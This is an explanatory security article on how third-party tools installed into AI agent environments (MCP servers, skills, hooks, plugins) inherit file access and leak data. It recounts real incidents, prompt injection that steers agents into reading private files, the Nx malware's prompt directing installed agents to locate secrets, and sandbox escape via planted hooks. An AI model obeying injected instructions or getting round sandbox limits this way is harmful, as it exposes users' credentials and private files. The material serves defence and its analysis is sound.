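# Limiting file access and monitoring uploads for third-party tools installed into AI agent environments

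## What is a third-party tool in an AI agent's environment, and what can it reach?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as reading files or running commands. People extend agents with third-party tools, which are software made by someone other than the user or the agent's maker. The agent can call these tools, or they can run beside it, to do jobs such as converting documents, querying databases or searching the web. Most run on the user's own computer with all the rights the user has there, so a tool that does one small job can usually also read the user's private keys and send them to any machine on the internet. This risk can be reduced by limiting the tool's file access to what its job requires and monitoring the data it still uploads.

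An agent works in a loop. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes one that writes documentation for source code. The agent first gets a list of what its tools can do. It then sends that list and the user's request to the language model, which usually runs on a provider's servers. The model replies with a request, such as to read a certain file. The agent calls a tool that can do this, adds the result to the text gathered so far (the context), and sends it all back to the model. The loop repeats until the model returns a final answer or the agent gives up, perhaps after too many tool calls. The model has no direct access to the disk and relies on the agent and its tools to use it.

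### The forms a tool takes

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. A program that offers tools through MCP is called a server, and the part of the agent that connects to it is called a client. Bühler and colleagues found more than 6,000 servers in a single directory. The July 2026 specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), defines two standard ways for clients and servers to exchange messages. The client starts a local server as a program on the user's machine and exchanges text with it over standard input and output. A remote server runs on someone else's machine, and the client reaches it over HTTP.

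A "server" can be an ordinary program on the user's own computer, although the word suggests a distant machine. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) repeats a warning that people who confuse these local executables with remote servers misjudge what each can reach. A remote server cannot open files on the user's disk and receives only what the agent sends it.

A skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to do a kind of task. The text of the instructions enters the model's context and steers what the agent does next, which can be enough to bring new code onto the machine. For example, the security company Prompt Security describes a skill for managing Python packages. When a user asks for help with a web request, the agent may use the skill to install a package for it.

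A hook is an action the agent performs automatically at a set moment, such as before every tool call. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a hook is often a shell command, but it can also post a description of the event that triggered it to a web server. A skill can bring its own hooks, which stay active for the rest of the session, according to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*. Anthropic also warns that hooks run with the credentials of the user's current environment and that malicious hook code can send the user's data out.

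Plugins bundle these parts. A Claude Code user installs one with a single command from a marketplace, and any developer can publish a marketplace. *Securing Claude Code plug-ins* (Kapner, 2026) notes that the marketplace system has no central vetting, no code signing and no runtime sandbox (limits that the operating system sets on what a process can reach). Whoever installs a plugin therefore trusts its developer and every step of that developer's release process. According to Rubinlake's *Claude Code Plugin Marketplace*, Anthropic warns that plugins can run any code with the user's privileges and that it does not control what they contain.

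The remaining forms are older than agents. An editor extension adds functions to a code editor. A command-line program is anything the agent can start from a shell. Both usually depend on packages, which are libraries written by other people that the installer downloads along with the tool.

| Form | Where its code runs | Under whose account |
|---|---|---|
| Local MCP server | In its own process, which the client starts | The user's |
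| Remote MCP server | On the operator's machine | The operator's |
| Skill | Scripts run in processes that the agent starts; the instructions only enter the model's context | The user's |
| Hook | In a process that the agent starts; some plugin hooks run inside the agent's own process; a web hook sends data to a remote server | The user's; for the remote server, its operator's |
| Plugin | Wherever its skills, hooks and servers run | Usually the user's |
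| Editor extension | Usually in a helper process of the editor | The user's |
| Command-line program | In a process that the agent's shell starts | The user's |
| Package | Inside the program that loads it; some also run a script during installation | That program's, so usually the user's |

### Inherited access

The right-hand column matters because operating systems normally decide whether a program may open a file based on the account it runs under, and mostly not on which program it is. Inherited access is the set of rights a process has only because it runs under the user's account.

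A hypothetical document converter, installed as a local MCP server, turns word-processor files and PDFs into plain text for an agent. Its maker says it processes files on the device. When a user asks the agent to summarise a contract, the agent calls the converter with the contract's location. The converter needs to read only that file, but it can normally open every other file the user can open, including last year's tax return and the SSH keys a developer uses to log in to other machines. It can also connect to any host and start other programs, which inherit the same access.

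An attacker can use that access without exploiting a flaw or needing a password. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, written by the protocol's maintainers, gives the example of a malicious one-line startup command that launches a package and then posts the user's private SSH key to an outside website.

Environment variables are a partial exception. These are named values that a process receives when it starts, and developers often keep service keys in them. The program that launches a local server controls how many of them the server gets. ExMCP, a library for building MCP clients and servers, passes on only a short list by default, and the full set only if the developer asks for it. That default is sensible but limits only environment variables, so the server can still read the same key if it is also in a settings file in the user's home directory.

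Permission prompts do not restrict most of this access. Gaire and colleagues describe how the host application (the program that contains the client) can hold a tool request until a person or a policy approves it, but the approval covers only the request. Once the converter receives the request, it gets files directly from the operating system, and those reads are not visible to the client. The converter is also already running when the first prompt appears, because the client has to start a server before it can list the server's tools. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) forbids a local server to write anything except valid messages to its output channel, but does not limit which files the server opens or which connections it makes.

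### Least privilege and deny by default

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the standard remedies in *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, the first part of their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of these, least privilege, means that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer had published a narrower version in 1974 which, as Seamons (2017) quotes it, applied only to programs and "privileged" users.

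Deny by default means refusing every access that nobody has explicitly granted. Saltzer and Schroeder call it "fail-safe defaults" and credit the idea to E. Glaser in 1965. They argue that it makes mistakes easier to notice. Suppose the user gives the converter an allow-list, a list of the only paths it may use, and forgets the downloads folder. The converter fails on the next downloaded file, and the user notices and fixes the list in a minute. If the user instead lists the folders the converter must not read and forgets one that holds cloud passwords, the converter keeps working, and the user may never notice that it can read them.

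Current guidance for MCP follows the same principles, though little of it is binding. The protocol's maintainers require a client that offers one-click installation to show the exact command and ask for consent before running it. They only recommend starting the server in a sandbox with minimal privileges and letting the user grant more. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the US National Security Agency advises operators to deny a server runtime access to any sensitive files or internal networks it does not need.

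Both principles govern what a program can read, so they don't protect a file that the program has to read, such as the contract. Saltzer and Schroeder used the term "confinement" for the problem of letting a borrowed program use data "while ensuring that the program cannot release the information". Confinement is harder because a file's contents can leave in more than one way.

### How a file's contents leave

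The simplest way is for the tool to send them itself. The converter reads the contract, opens a connection and uploads the text. The recipient may be the converter's maker, an analytics or crash-reporting company that the maker uses, or a thief. The agent may not notice, because the connection does not pass through it. Bühler and colleagues reprint the code of a supposed Google Maps server. One of its functions builds a numeric internet address from character codes and uses it in place of Google's, so every lookup through that function goes to a stranger. Nothing in the tool's description suggests this.

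A tool can also disclose a file without connecting to the network itself. The converter returns the contract's text to the agent, which adds it to the context and sends the context to the model. Red Hat describes the MCP client as dealing with the model and the server as dealing with the tools. The model provider therefore receives the contract, as does any company that relays requests to the model or hosts it for the provider. This is how the loop normally works whenever a tool returns private text, unless the model runs on the user's own machine.

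The agent may also pass the text to another tool. After reading the contract, it might paste a clause into a web search, file a summary in an online task tracker or attach the text to an email. The operator of that service then receives the data. The NSA notes that MCP servers with no direct link to each other can still see information that the client shares freely among them. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists this as a separate threat, in which an attacker chains individually harmless tools to move data off the machine. It can also happen without an attacker, when the model runs a search to help with its task. A hook that posts to a web server before each tool call also sends the server's operator the call's input, which may include text from the contract.

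Blocking the converter's connections stops only the upload the converter makes itself. When the text goes to the model provider or to another tool, the agent sends it, and the agent can't work without its network connection.

"Works locally" is a weak promise because it describes only where the computing happens. The maker of the converter can truthfully say that it processes files on the device, and the contract may still reach three different companies: the maker, in an error report; the model provider, as part of the context; and a search engine, as a query. The NSA recommends a local server for private data, to reduce the risk of leaks, and also tells operators to filter outgoing connections. These recommendations are consistent because a local server removes only one certain recipient, the remote operator who would have needed the document to convert it. Running the server locally also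 lets a third party's program inherit access to the user's whole account.

### Malice, flaws and over-collection

A tool may be malicious because its author wrote it to steal, or because someone took over a legitimate project and added the theft in an update. Kapner's point about release processes applies to the second case, because a user who checked the converter carefully in March has learned little about the June version.

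A tool written in good faith may still have an exploitable flaw. Suppose the converter follows links inside a document without checking where they lead. An outsider can then send the user a document that links to a private file, and the converter will copy that file into its output. The operating system handles this read like any other.

A tool can also over-collect, meaning it sends more data than the task needs, with or without ill intent. The converter's maker might have each error report include the whole document to learn why some files fail. Or the converter might return all ninety pages of the contract, with comments and deleted passages, when the agent needed one clause. Over-collection differs from having too much access, which Shen and colleagues list as a separate threat. A tool can have access to the whole disk without sending anything, and one limited to a single file can still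 send all of it. The maker may disclose over-collection in a privacy policy that few users read.

The sources of risk call for partly different checks. Checking the author's reputation may help against malice, but it reveals little about flaws, and a reputable company can still collect too much data from many users. A company's error reports are easier to find in network traffic than a thief's uploads, because the company usually has no reason to hide them. Limits on file access work against all these risks, because the operating system blocks a forbidden read whatever the reason for it. Saltzer and Schroeder's first justification for least privilege was that it limits the damage from accidents and errors.

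Such limits cannot stop a harmful act that the tool's permissions allow. Bühler and colleagues accept this gap in their own access-control system. If the converter may read the contract and contact its maker's server for updates, no rule about paths and destinations will stop it from sending the contract to that server.

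## How do installed tools come to read or leak files they do not need?

An email tool needs permission to send email, and its developer can misuse that permission to copy every message. In September 2025 the security company Koi found a tool that did this. Postmark, which delivers email for other companies' software, offers an MCP server on GitHub that lets agents send messages. An outside developer copied its code and published it as postmark-mcp on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. In version 1.0.16 the developer added one line that put an outside address in the blind-copy field of every message the tool sent. Koi points out that such messages can contain password resets, invoices and internal memos. Postmark says it had no part in the package and had never published its server on npm before the incident.

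The copies left as part of messages that users had asked their agents to send. The added line read no extra file and needed no extra connection, so limits on files and destinations would not have stopped it. Koi's automated scanner flagged version 1.0.16 because the package's behaviour had changed, and Koi's researchers then found the line. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted them, but that did not remove it where people had already installed it.

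The published figures combine download counts with guesses. The Hacker News, a security news site, reports 1,643 downloads in total, while Koi reports 1,500 a week. Both can be right because the package was new. The developer uploaded it on 15 September, and OSV, an open database of flawed and malicious software, published the entry *Malicious code in postmark-mcp (npm)* (2025) on 26 September. Koi estimated the number of copied emails by assuming that 20% of a week's downloads were in active use, that each belonged to a different organisation (300 in all), and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. That gives 3,000 to 15,000 copied emails a day, but nobody measured the actual number. The number of downloads also differs from the number of users, since automated build systems download packages too.

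Koi also says a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious, and Postmark writes that the developer built trust over 15 versions. But the developer had only two days to do this, because version 1.0.16 came out on 17 September. The package probably gained more credibility from Postmark's name and working code than from any track record.

### Theft during installation

Attackers can also take over a package that many people already use, as they did with Nx, a program for building and managing large codebases. The Hacker News (2025) reported over 3.5 million weekly downloads of Nx, while Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the maintainers' account of the attack, gives about 6 million weekly installs.

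The Nx project had an automated job on GitHub that printed the title of each proposed code change. The job inserted the title into a shell command, so anyone could run commands by putting them in a title. The maintainers removed the job on 22 August 2025, a day after adding it, but outdated branches still contained a copy. On 24 August, attackers used one of those branches to steal the token the project used to publish to npm. Two days later, they published malicious versions of Nx.

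Those versions carried a script that npm runs automatically after installing a package. According to the maintainers' advisory, which OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* reproduces, the script searched the disk for text files and collected file paths and credentials. It also tried to use AI tools already on the machine, such as Claude and Gemini. The advisory includes the prompt, which instructed the agent to find text, configuration and environment files and write their locations, but not their contents, to a temporary file. The attackers could leave part of the search to an agent with the same inherited access as the script.

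The script used GitHub's command-line program, which many developers are already logged in to, to create a public repository in the victim's own account and post the stolen data there in encoded form. Developers' machines routinely contact GitHub, so the destination alone would not have looked suspicious.

A user reported the problem in a GitHub issue at 8:30 in the evening, two hours after the first malicious release. A maintainer noticed it at 9:58, and npm removed the main packages at 10:44. Strumpflohner credits the detection to missing provenance, a signed record of which build system produced a package. The advisory's timeline suggests that the user's report came first and that the missing provenance then showed the maintainers that the packages had not come from their usual build system. Provenance did not protect anyone at installation, because npm also installs packages without it.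 The postmortem's figure of four hours excludes two smaller packages, which npm did not remove until 6:20 the next morning.

Some victims had never chosen to install Nx in any project. Their editor extension, Nx Console, downloaded the latest version of Nx just to check its version number, so opening the editor that evening was enough to run the malicious script. The maintainers also list AI agents among programs that may install a package without the user intending it.

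The npm package mcp-server-pg, whose name suggests a server for PostgreSQL databases, collected identities instead of passwords. According to OSV's *Malicious code in mcp-server-pg (npm)* (2026), published in July, its installation script read:

- the names of the computer and the user, and the current folder;
- email addresses from Git's settings and from the project's history;
- the comments in SSH public keys, which often contain an email address;
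- the user's GitHub login, Google Cloud account and project, and AWS profile names;
- the computer's domain-name settings, which can identify an employer.

The script posted all of this to a fixed address on Google's Cloud Run hosting service. According to a comment in the code, the data was "anonymous diagnostics" and the script sent no credentials. Users could turn off the collection with an environment variable, but the package's README did not disclose what the script collected or where the data went. The script ran as soon as npm installed the package, so users had to know about the variable beforehand.

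The analysis in the database comes from Amazon Inspector, Amazon's security scanner, and does not record what first drew attention to the package. OpenSourceMalware's *Cybersecurity Startup Publishes Infostealers to NPM* traced a group of fake AI packages from June 2026 that posted to the same address, and OSV lists that address for one of them, anthropic-toolkit. OpenSourceMalware attributes the group to the unnamed founder of a cybersecurity startup and theorizes that the founder may have wanted a dataset for a product. It does not mention mcp-server-pg, but the shared address makes a common operator likely.

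Whether this was theft or extreme over-collection depends partly on intent, which nobody has established. Amazon's analysis classifies it as exfiltration, whatever the author called it, because the script gathered identifying data in bulk without telling the user. That seems right, because a database tool doesn't need the email addresses of its user's colleagues. In the same database entry, GitHub advises users to treat the whole computer as compromised and replace every secret on it. Amazon's description contains no evidence of that much damage, but the advice is a reasonable precaution after running a stranger's code. Established companies' tools can over-collect too, as xAI's coding agent Grok Build did.

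OpenSourceMalware argues that identity data can be worth more than a stolen key, because the victim can replace a key within hours but keeps the same employer, colleagues and email addresses. An attacker could use these details to write convincing phishing messages. The script in the related packages skipped the AWS file that holds keys and read the neighbouring file that holds profile names, so a rule that protected only passwords and keys would have left most of the identity data exposed.

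Such attacks have continued. In September, *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* (Zanki, 2026) reported that attackers had compromised a plugin that gives agents long-term memory and used it to steal developers' secrets.

### What an approval covers

Many agents ask the user to approve tool calls, but Nx and mcp-server-pg read files during installation, before there was any call to approve. Other malicious tools act as soon as the agent starts them. In November 2026 the security company Apiiro reported two fake MCP servers disguised as tools for checking a user's points on cryptocurrency exchanges. According to ThreatRoundup's summary of the report, *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026), each server started a background task at launch, and in Apiiro's test the task fetched its main payload about 18 seconds later. The Hacker News' *Fake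 MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) reports that the servers launched a data stealer and a program that hijacks the clipboard before the agent's first tool call.

A user could have approved an email sent through postmark-mcp without preventing the leak. An approval prompt can show the recipient and text that the agent chose, but the server added the blind copy after it received the request.

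Non-malicious tools have the same gap between what the user approves and what the program can do. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies how an outsider can steer such a tool to a file it does not need for its job. The outsider starts with prompt injection, placing instructions in text the agent will read so that the model follows them. Security researcher Yarden Porat, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), gives a project's README file, an issue description and a web page as examples of such text. The agent then calls an ordinary tool with an argument the outsider chose, and the tool opens the file using the access it inherited from the user.

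Huang and colleagues define the problem by comparing what a tool can be made to do with what its job justifies. A tool *t* has a declared contract, which consists of its name, its description and the schema of its arguments. A call with arguments *a* produces a set of effects *E(t, a)*. Each effect is a file paired with "read" or "write". *Reach(t)* collects the effects of every set of arguments that an outsider could steer:

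*Reach(t)* = the union of *E(t, a)* over all such *a*.

This set depends on what the program's code does and on what the operating system allows. A modest description does not make it smaller.

The justified scope, *B(t; d)*, is the set of reads and writes that the contract supports in a particular deployment *d*. The deployment includes the server's version, its launch settings, the folder the user meant it to work in and the files present at the start. The scope also includes whatever the program needs in order to run, such as its libraries. A violation exists when

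*Reach(t)* ⊄ *B(t; d)*,

meaning that an outsider could cause at least one read or write that the tool's job does not justify. Huang and colleagues call this "filesystem capability laundering", because the excess access takes place under cover of a harmless-looking call.

Whether the document converter has a violation depends on how it is deployed. Suppose its code opens any file whose path it is given. If the user set it up for a folder of contracts, its ability to open last year's tax return is a violation, because the return is outside *B*. If the user wants it to convert any document on the disk, the return is inside *B*, and the same code can open it without a violation. Huang and colleagues therefore look for evidence of what the user and developer intended. They treat launch settings, documented working folders and the developer's own path checks as strong evidence, and a tool's name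 as weak evidence.

Approving a call changes neither set, because the approval covers only the request. The definition leaves out much of what malicious tools do. For example, postmark-mcp copied every email without an outsider steering it.

### Two flaws in Anthropic's Git server

Anthropic's Git MCP server, a Python package called mcp-server-git, had two flaws of this kind. Git is a program that records successive versions of the files in a project folder, called a repository. To save a new version, a user first stages the changed files, which copies their contents into Git's own database. A staged diff shows the changes waiting to be saved. The server lets an agent stage, view and save changes through separate tools.

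The git_add tool stages files, given a repository's location and a list of files. It needs access only to files inside that repository, but before version 2026.1.14 it did not check that the listed files were there. It passed the list to the Python library GitPython, which did not check relative paths either. An outsider who influenced the list could therefore make the tool copy a private key from elsewhere on the disk into the repository's database. A request for the staged diff would then return the key's text to the agent.

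A careful user might reject a request to stage files if the list includes one outside the project. But that file's contents appear only in the response to a later request, which lists only the repository and looks to the person approving it like an ordinary command to display changes.

The maintainers fixed the flaw (CVE-2026-27735) by handing staging to Git's own command-line program, which rejects files outside the repository, according to OSV's *mcp-server-git : Path traversal in git_add allows staging files outside repository boundaries* (2026).

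The other flaw, CVE-2025-68143, was in git_init, which creates a repository. It accepted any location the server process could reach, even outside the user's workspace. An outsider could make it turn the folder that holds the user's SSH keys into a repository. The staging and diff tools could then read the keys without leaving that repository. Even a perfect check in git_add would have allowed this, because the files were inside the repository, so git_init needed to check the location before creating the repository.

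The maintainers removed the git_init tool in version 2025.9.25 because they intended the server only for existing repositories, according to OSV's *mcp-server-git's unrestricted git_init tool allows repository creation at arbitrary filesystem locations* (2025). Porat had reported the flaw, and one of Huang's co-authors wrote the fix.

A launch option was also supposed to restrict the server to one repository, but the server did not enforce it, so later tool calls could still name another. OSV's *mcp-server-git has missing path validation when using --repository flag* (2025) describes the fix, which follows any links to find the real locations of both repositories, then checks that the permitted one contains the requested one. Users who had set the option before the December 2025 fix had good reason to believe that the server was confined. Those who installed the fix still had the git_add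 flaw until the January release.

*How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic's Official Git MCP Server*, from Porat's company, Cyata, explains that reading a file this way puts its contents into the model's context but does not directly exfiltrate them. To get them, the outsider needs a further step, such as persuading the agent to pass them to another tool. Git itself can provide that step, because a staged file can become part of a saved version that the user later uploads to a shared server.

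### How common the problem is

Huang and colleagues used an automated system, MCP-FSD, to search for similar flaws. It collected server listings, started the servers it could run, and used a language model to sort them into 12 categories by function. The model also flagged signs that a server handled files. A separate analysis of the source code looked for places where an argument could determine which file a tool opened, and for missing or faulty checks there.

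| Step | Result | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue from nine registries | 21,097 | Server listings |
| Selection for a startup test | 7,222 | Local, open-source servers |
| Triage | 4,806 | Servers that started and listed their tools |
| Signs of file access | 2,131 | Triaged servers |
| Signs of file access, but no file-system label | 787 | Triaged servers (16.4%) |
| Possible flaws in the source code | 2,818 | Servers, out of 4,292 with results |
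| Confirmation by a three-case test | 150 | Tools paired with an access policy |

The 16.4% is the share of servers, 787 in all, that appeared to handle files although the model had not put them in the file-system category. It is a screening signal and does not measure how many servers are vulnerable. For example, a server that gives an agent a memory would count if it saved its notes to disk, which is normal behaviour. The other 83.6% can include unsafe servers, because a file-system server with a faulty path check is kept out of the 787 by its label. Huang and colleagues had no independently labelled set of servers to test the signal's accuracy.

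The 150 confirmed instances are much better evidence, but they don't give a rate either. They count tools, while the triage figure counts servers, and the system selected tools that looked likely to return a file's contents. The sample also comes mostly from a few sources. Node and Python servers make up 97% of the servers that remained after startup, and a single registry supplied 84% of the successful startups. The sample excludes remote servers, closed-source servers and servers that failed to start.

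To confirm a flaw, the system first planted a fake credential outside the tool's inferred scope and a harmless file inside it. The credential served as a canary, a unique fake secret whose appearance elsewhere proves that a program read or sent it. The system then ran three cases:

1. It made the harmful call without a sandbox. The case succeeded if the tool's response contained the fake credential.
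2. It made an ordinary call on the harmless file inside a sandbox that enforced the inferred scope. The tool had to do its job without the sandbox refusing anything.
3. It repeated the harmful call inside the same sandbox. The credential had to be absent, and the response had to show either a refusal or no disclosure.

The unsandboxed call shows that the leak is real, the ordinary call checks that the sandbox does not stop leaks merely by breaking the tool, and the repeated harmful call shows that the limits stop the leak. The Git server's git_add passed all three cases. It returned the fake credential without a sandbox, staged the harmless file inside one, and got a "permission denied" error when it tried to reach the credential from there. Huang and colleagues did not run this test on git_init and relied on reading the code instead.

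In 136 of the 150 instances, the proof was the exact text of the fake credential. In the other 14, it was another sign, such as a file the tool had written or a change in the form of its response. A file path in the argument was enough to exploit the flaw in 144 instances, while the other six needed the path inside a correctly formatted file, such as a Word document. In 38 instances, the harmful call got past a check the developer had written.

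Path checks are easy to get wrong. An older flaw in the MCP project's Filesystem server came from comparing only the beginning of a path's text. With a check like that, permission for a folder called "work" also gives access to a neighbouring folder called "work-private". Huang and colleagues note that the MCP toolkit for TypeScript has no built-in function for checking paths, so developers have to write their own.

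The test assumed that the agent would make the tool call, so the 150 instances don't show how often a real model would follow an outsider's instructions or a user would refuse the request in daily use. The system tested only selected tools and call sequences, so it could miss leaks that arise when two separate tools work together. It looked mainly for disclosed contents and did not systematically test whether tools could write or delete files outside their scope.

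The inferred scope is the weakest part. A language model drafts a policy from the folders in the server's launch settings, the arguments that hold file paths, and the tool's description. The system then adds locations that the source code shows the tool needs, and separates files the tool may change from files it may only read. For git_add, this gives write access to the repository and read access to the program's libraries. The system checks that an ordinary call still works and that some part of the disk remains off limits, so that the fake credential can be placed there.

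Huang and colleagues did not measure how accurate these inferred scopes are. A scope that is too narrow makes legitimate access look like a violation, and one that is too wide hides real violations. The three-case test cannot show whether a scope is accurate, because the system uses the same inferred scope to place the credential and to configure the sandbox. If the scope is too narrow, a tool can return the credential while doing its proper work, the sandbox can block that work, and the result still counts as a confirmed flaw. One successful ordinary call shows only that the scope is wide enough for that call.

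This is a small worry for the Git server because the repository is a clear boundary and the maintainers accepted that the tools should stay within it. Of the 13 findings that Huang and colleagues reported to developers, 11 rested on evidence in the source code or configuration, such as a path check or a fixed storage folder, and two relied on the scope implied by the tool's contract. They acknowledge that a tool called read_build_log is harder to judge because its name does not specify which folders it may read.

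## Which credential stores, configuration directories and private files should be denied by default?

Users who don't know exactly which files a tool needs can still name many that it doesn't. A document converter, for example, doesn't need SSH keys, browser cookies or old text messages. The best default is to deny access to the user's whole home directory and allow only the folder the tool works on, because this also protects files nobody thought to list. A list of known targets is still useful because some products leave everything readable unless the user denies access to specific paths. The list also helps users judge requests to restore access.

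### Keys, logins and wallets

A credential store is a file, directory or system service that holds keys, passwords, tokens or session cookies. The table starts from the list of macOS and Linux stores included in version 0.58.0 of nono, an open-source sandbox for command-line programs. It adds the usual Windows locations and several stores that nono leaves out, such as cryptocurrency wallets. In the table, `~` means the user's home directory. On Windows, this is `%USERPROFILE%`, which normally contains the `%APPDATA%` and `%LOCALAPPDATA%` folders.

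| What it holds | macOS and Linux | Windows | What a thief could do | Tools that may need it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSH keys | `~/.ssh` | `%USERPROFILE%\.ssh` | Log in to servers and code-hosting accounts as the user | SSH and Git clients, deployment tools |
| GPG keys | `~/.gnupg` | `%APPDATA%\gnupg` | Decrypt files, or sign software in the user's name | Signing and mail-encryption tools |
| AWS, Google Cloud and Azure logins | `~/.aws`, `~/.config/gcloud`, `~/.azure` | `%USERPROFILE%\.aws`, `%APPDATA%\gcloud`, `%USERPROFILE%\.azure` | Copy or delete company data, or rent computers at the victim's expense | The cloud providers' command-line programs |
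| Kubernetes and Docker logins | `~/.kube`, `~/.docker` | `%USERPROFILE%\.kube`, `%USERPROFILE%\.docker` | Control a cluster of servers, or replace the software images it runs | Cluster managers, image builders |
| Git and GitHub tokens | `~/.git-credentials`, `~/.netrc`, `~/.config/gh` | `%USERPROFILE%\.git-credentials`, `%USERPROFILE%\_netrc`, `%APPDATA%\GitHub CLI` | Copy private code, or add malicious changes to it | Git clients, release tools |
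| Package-registry tokens | `~/.npmrc`, `~/.pypirc`, `~/.cargo/credentials.toml` | The same names in `%USERPROFILE%` | Publish a malicious version of the user's packages | Publishing commands; installers of private packages |
| System keychain | macOS: `~/Library/Keychains`; Linux: `~/.local/share/keyrings` | The `Microsoft\Credentials` and `Microsoft\Protect` folders in `%APPDATA%`, and `Microsoft\Credentials` in `%LOCALAPPDATA%` | Recover passwords saved by many programs | An agent that stores its own login there |
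| Password managers | `~/.password-store`, `~/.config/op`; 1Password's folders in `~/Library` on macOS | `%LOCALAPPDATA%\1Password`; KeePass files wherever the user saved them | Try to guess the master password, then enter every account | The manager's own command-line program |
| Browser profiles | macOS: `~/Library/Safari`, and `Google/Chrome` and `Firefox` in `~/Library/Application Support`; Linux: `~/.config/google-chrome`, `~/.mozilla/firefox` | `%LOCALAPPDATA%\Google\Chrome\User Data`, `%APPDATA%\Mozilla\Firefox` | Use session cookies to enter accounts without a password | Browser-automation tools, which can usually use an empty profile |
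| Cryptocurrency wallets | macOS: `~/Library/Application Support/Bitcoin`, `~/Library/Ethereum`; Linux: `~/.bitcoin`, `~/.ethereum`; both: `~/.electrum` | `Bitcoin` and `Ethereum` in `%LOCALAPPDATA%`; `Electrum` and older `Bitcoin` folders in `%APPDATA%` | Transfer the money, with no bank to reverse the payment | The wallet program |

Many cryptocurrency wallets are browser extensions, so a rule for the browser profile protects those as well.

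Denying a whole folder is safer than denying only the file in it that obviously holds a secret. *Claude Code sandbox* (Reehals, 2026) suggests a short starting list that blocks `~/.aws/credentials`. But Amazon's command-line program also keeps temporary login tokens in cache folders under `~/.aws`, and the `config` file there has the profile names that the fake AI packages of June 2026 collected. Blocking `~/.aws` protects the credentials, tokens and profile names.

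Encryption makes some stores less useful to a thief. A thief who copies a macOS keychain or password-manager vault can't read it without its password. Chrome on macOS encrypts its cookies with a key stored in the keychain, while Firefox leaves its cookies unencrypted. Many of the cloud, Git and package-registry files contain secrets in plain text, and SSH keys without a passphrase are also unencrypted.

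Each exception should name the program it applies to, if the access-control software allows that. North Pole Security's *File-Access Authorization* gives an example rule for Santa, a macOS security tool. The rule blocks every program except Chrome and the system's search indexer from reading Chrome's cookies, so the browser keeps working.

An exception for a whole sandbox is riskier. nono blocks the macOS keychain, but its optional settings for Claude Code and for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, allow reading and writing the login keychain. zerobox, another sandbox, has the same exception for Codex. The agents need this access if they store their own logins in the keychain. But Hinds explains in *Introducing nono* that every program started inside the sandbox runs under the same restrictions, so it gets the same exceptions. If the agent starts a document converter there, the converter can open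 the keychain files too. Running the converter in a separate sandbox without the exception avoids this.

### The agent's own files

The deny list should include the agent's own folders, which nono's list omits. Claude Code uses `~/.claude` and `~/.claude.json`, Codex uses `~/.codex`, and the code editor Cursor uses `~/.cursor`. On Windows, these have the same names in the user's profile folder. The Claude desktop app has its own MCP configuration in `~/Library/Application Support/Claude` on macOS or `%APPDATA%\Claude` on Windows. A project can also contain agent files, such as `.mcp.json` and its own `.claude` folder.

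These files can contain working logins. Anthropic says Claude Code saves its keys and tokens in the keychain on macOS when it can. On Linux it saves them in a file that only the user's account can open, and on Windows in a file with the same protection as the rest of the user's profile. Neither restriction stops a third-party tool, because the tool runs under that account. OpenAI's Codex also saves its login in a file by default, but it can use the system keyring instead.

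According to Anthropic, `~/.claude.json` holds the user's login session, MCP server configurations, and a record of which tools and projects the user trusts. MCP configurations often include the keys that servers use to log in to other services. Claude Code also keeps the five most recent backups of its configuration files, so a deny rule that names only the current file leaves older copies readable.

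Claude Code and Codex also save transcripts of past conversations in their folders. A transcript includes tool output, so it may contain the text of a contract or a database password that the agent displayed while fixing a bug months earlier. Someone who steals the transcripts gets material from the user's files in one place, along with an explanation of what the user was doing.

### Why the rules must also cover writing

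A tool that can't read a secret may still get it by changing a file that another program trusts. Suppose a sandbox stops the converter from reading `~/.ssh` but lets it write to `~/.claude/settings.json`. The converter adds a hook to that file. In the next session, Claude Code runs the hook outside the sandbox with the user's full access, and the hook copies the keys.

Shell startup files such as `.zshrc` and `.bashrc` give an attacker the same opportunity, because the shell runs their commands whenever the user opens a terminal. Git runs the scripts in a project's `.git/hooks` folder during actions such as saving a new version. A tool could also steer the agent in later sessions by adding an instruction to a skill, without needing a new program.

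Credential folders need write protection too, because some of their configuration files can start programs. An SSH configuration can specify a command to run before each connection, and AWS and Kubernetes configurations can specify a program that supplies credentials. An attacker who can write to these files, even without being able to read them, can make the user's next `ssh`, `aws` or `kubectl` command run malicious code. An attacker can also change `.npmrc` so that npm downloads packages from the attacker's server.

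Anthropic therefore blocks sandboxed commands from writing to certain files, even in folders the commands can otherwise change. These include Claude Code's settings, skills and hooks, `.mcp.json`, shell startup files in the working folder, editor settings and Git hooks. Users can't exempt individual paths and can remove the protection only by turning off file isolation entirely. Codex makes `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` read-only inside the workspace, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

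Neither list can include every file that a tool or user will later run. OpenAI's *Permissions* warns that other tools or users may later execute a changed build step or package-manager hook outside the sandbox. A user who grants write access beyond the project should also exclude program folders, such as `~/.local/bin`, and login startup folders, which include `~/Library/LaunchAgents` on macOS, `~/.config/autostart` on Linux and the Startup folder on Windows. The same applies to editor extensions. One of nono's optional groups grants write access to `~/.vscode`, where Visual Studio Code keeps the extensions it loads at launch.

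It is less clear whether reading should be denied for some of these files. A sample configuration from Anthropic lets Claude read `~/.zshrc` without asking, while nono blocks that file because startup files may contain secrets. Developers often put service keys there so that every terminal has them, and those who do should follow nono's rule. Git's main settings file, `.gitconfig`, is usually safe to read, and many tools need to read it but seldom need to change it.

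### Private files that hold no password

The default policy should block access to the Documents, Desktop and Downloads folders, along with folders that sync with iCloud, OneDrive or Dropbox. For most people, the worst files to have stolen from a home directory might be tax returns, medical letters or other people's messages, because a user can cancel a stolen key but can't make exposed information private again.

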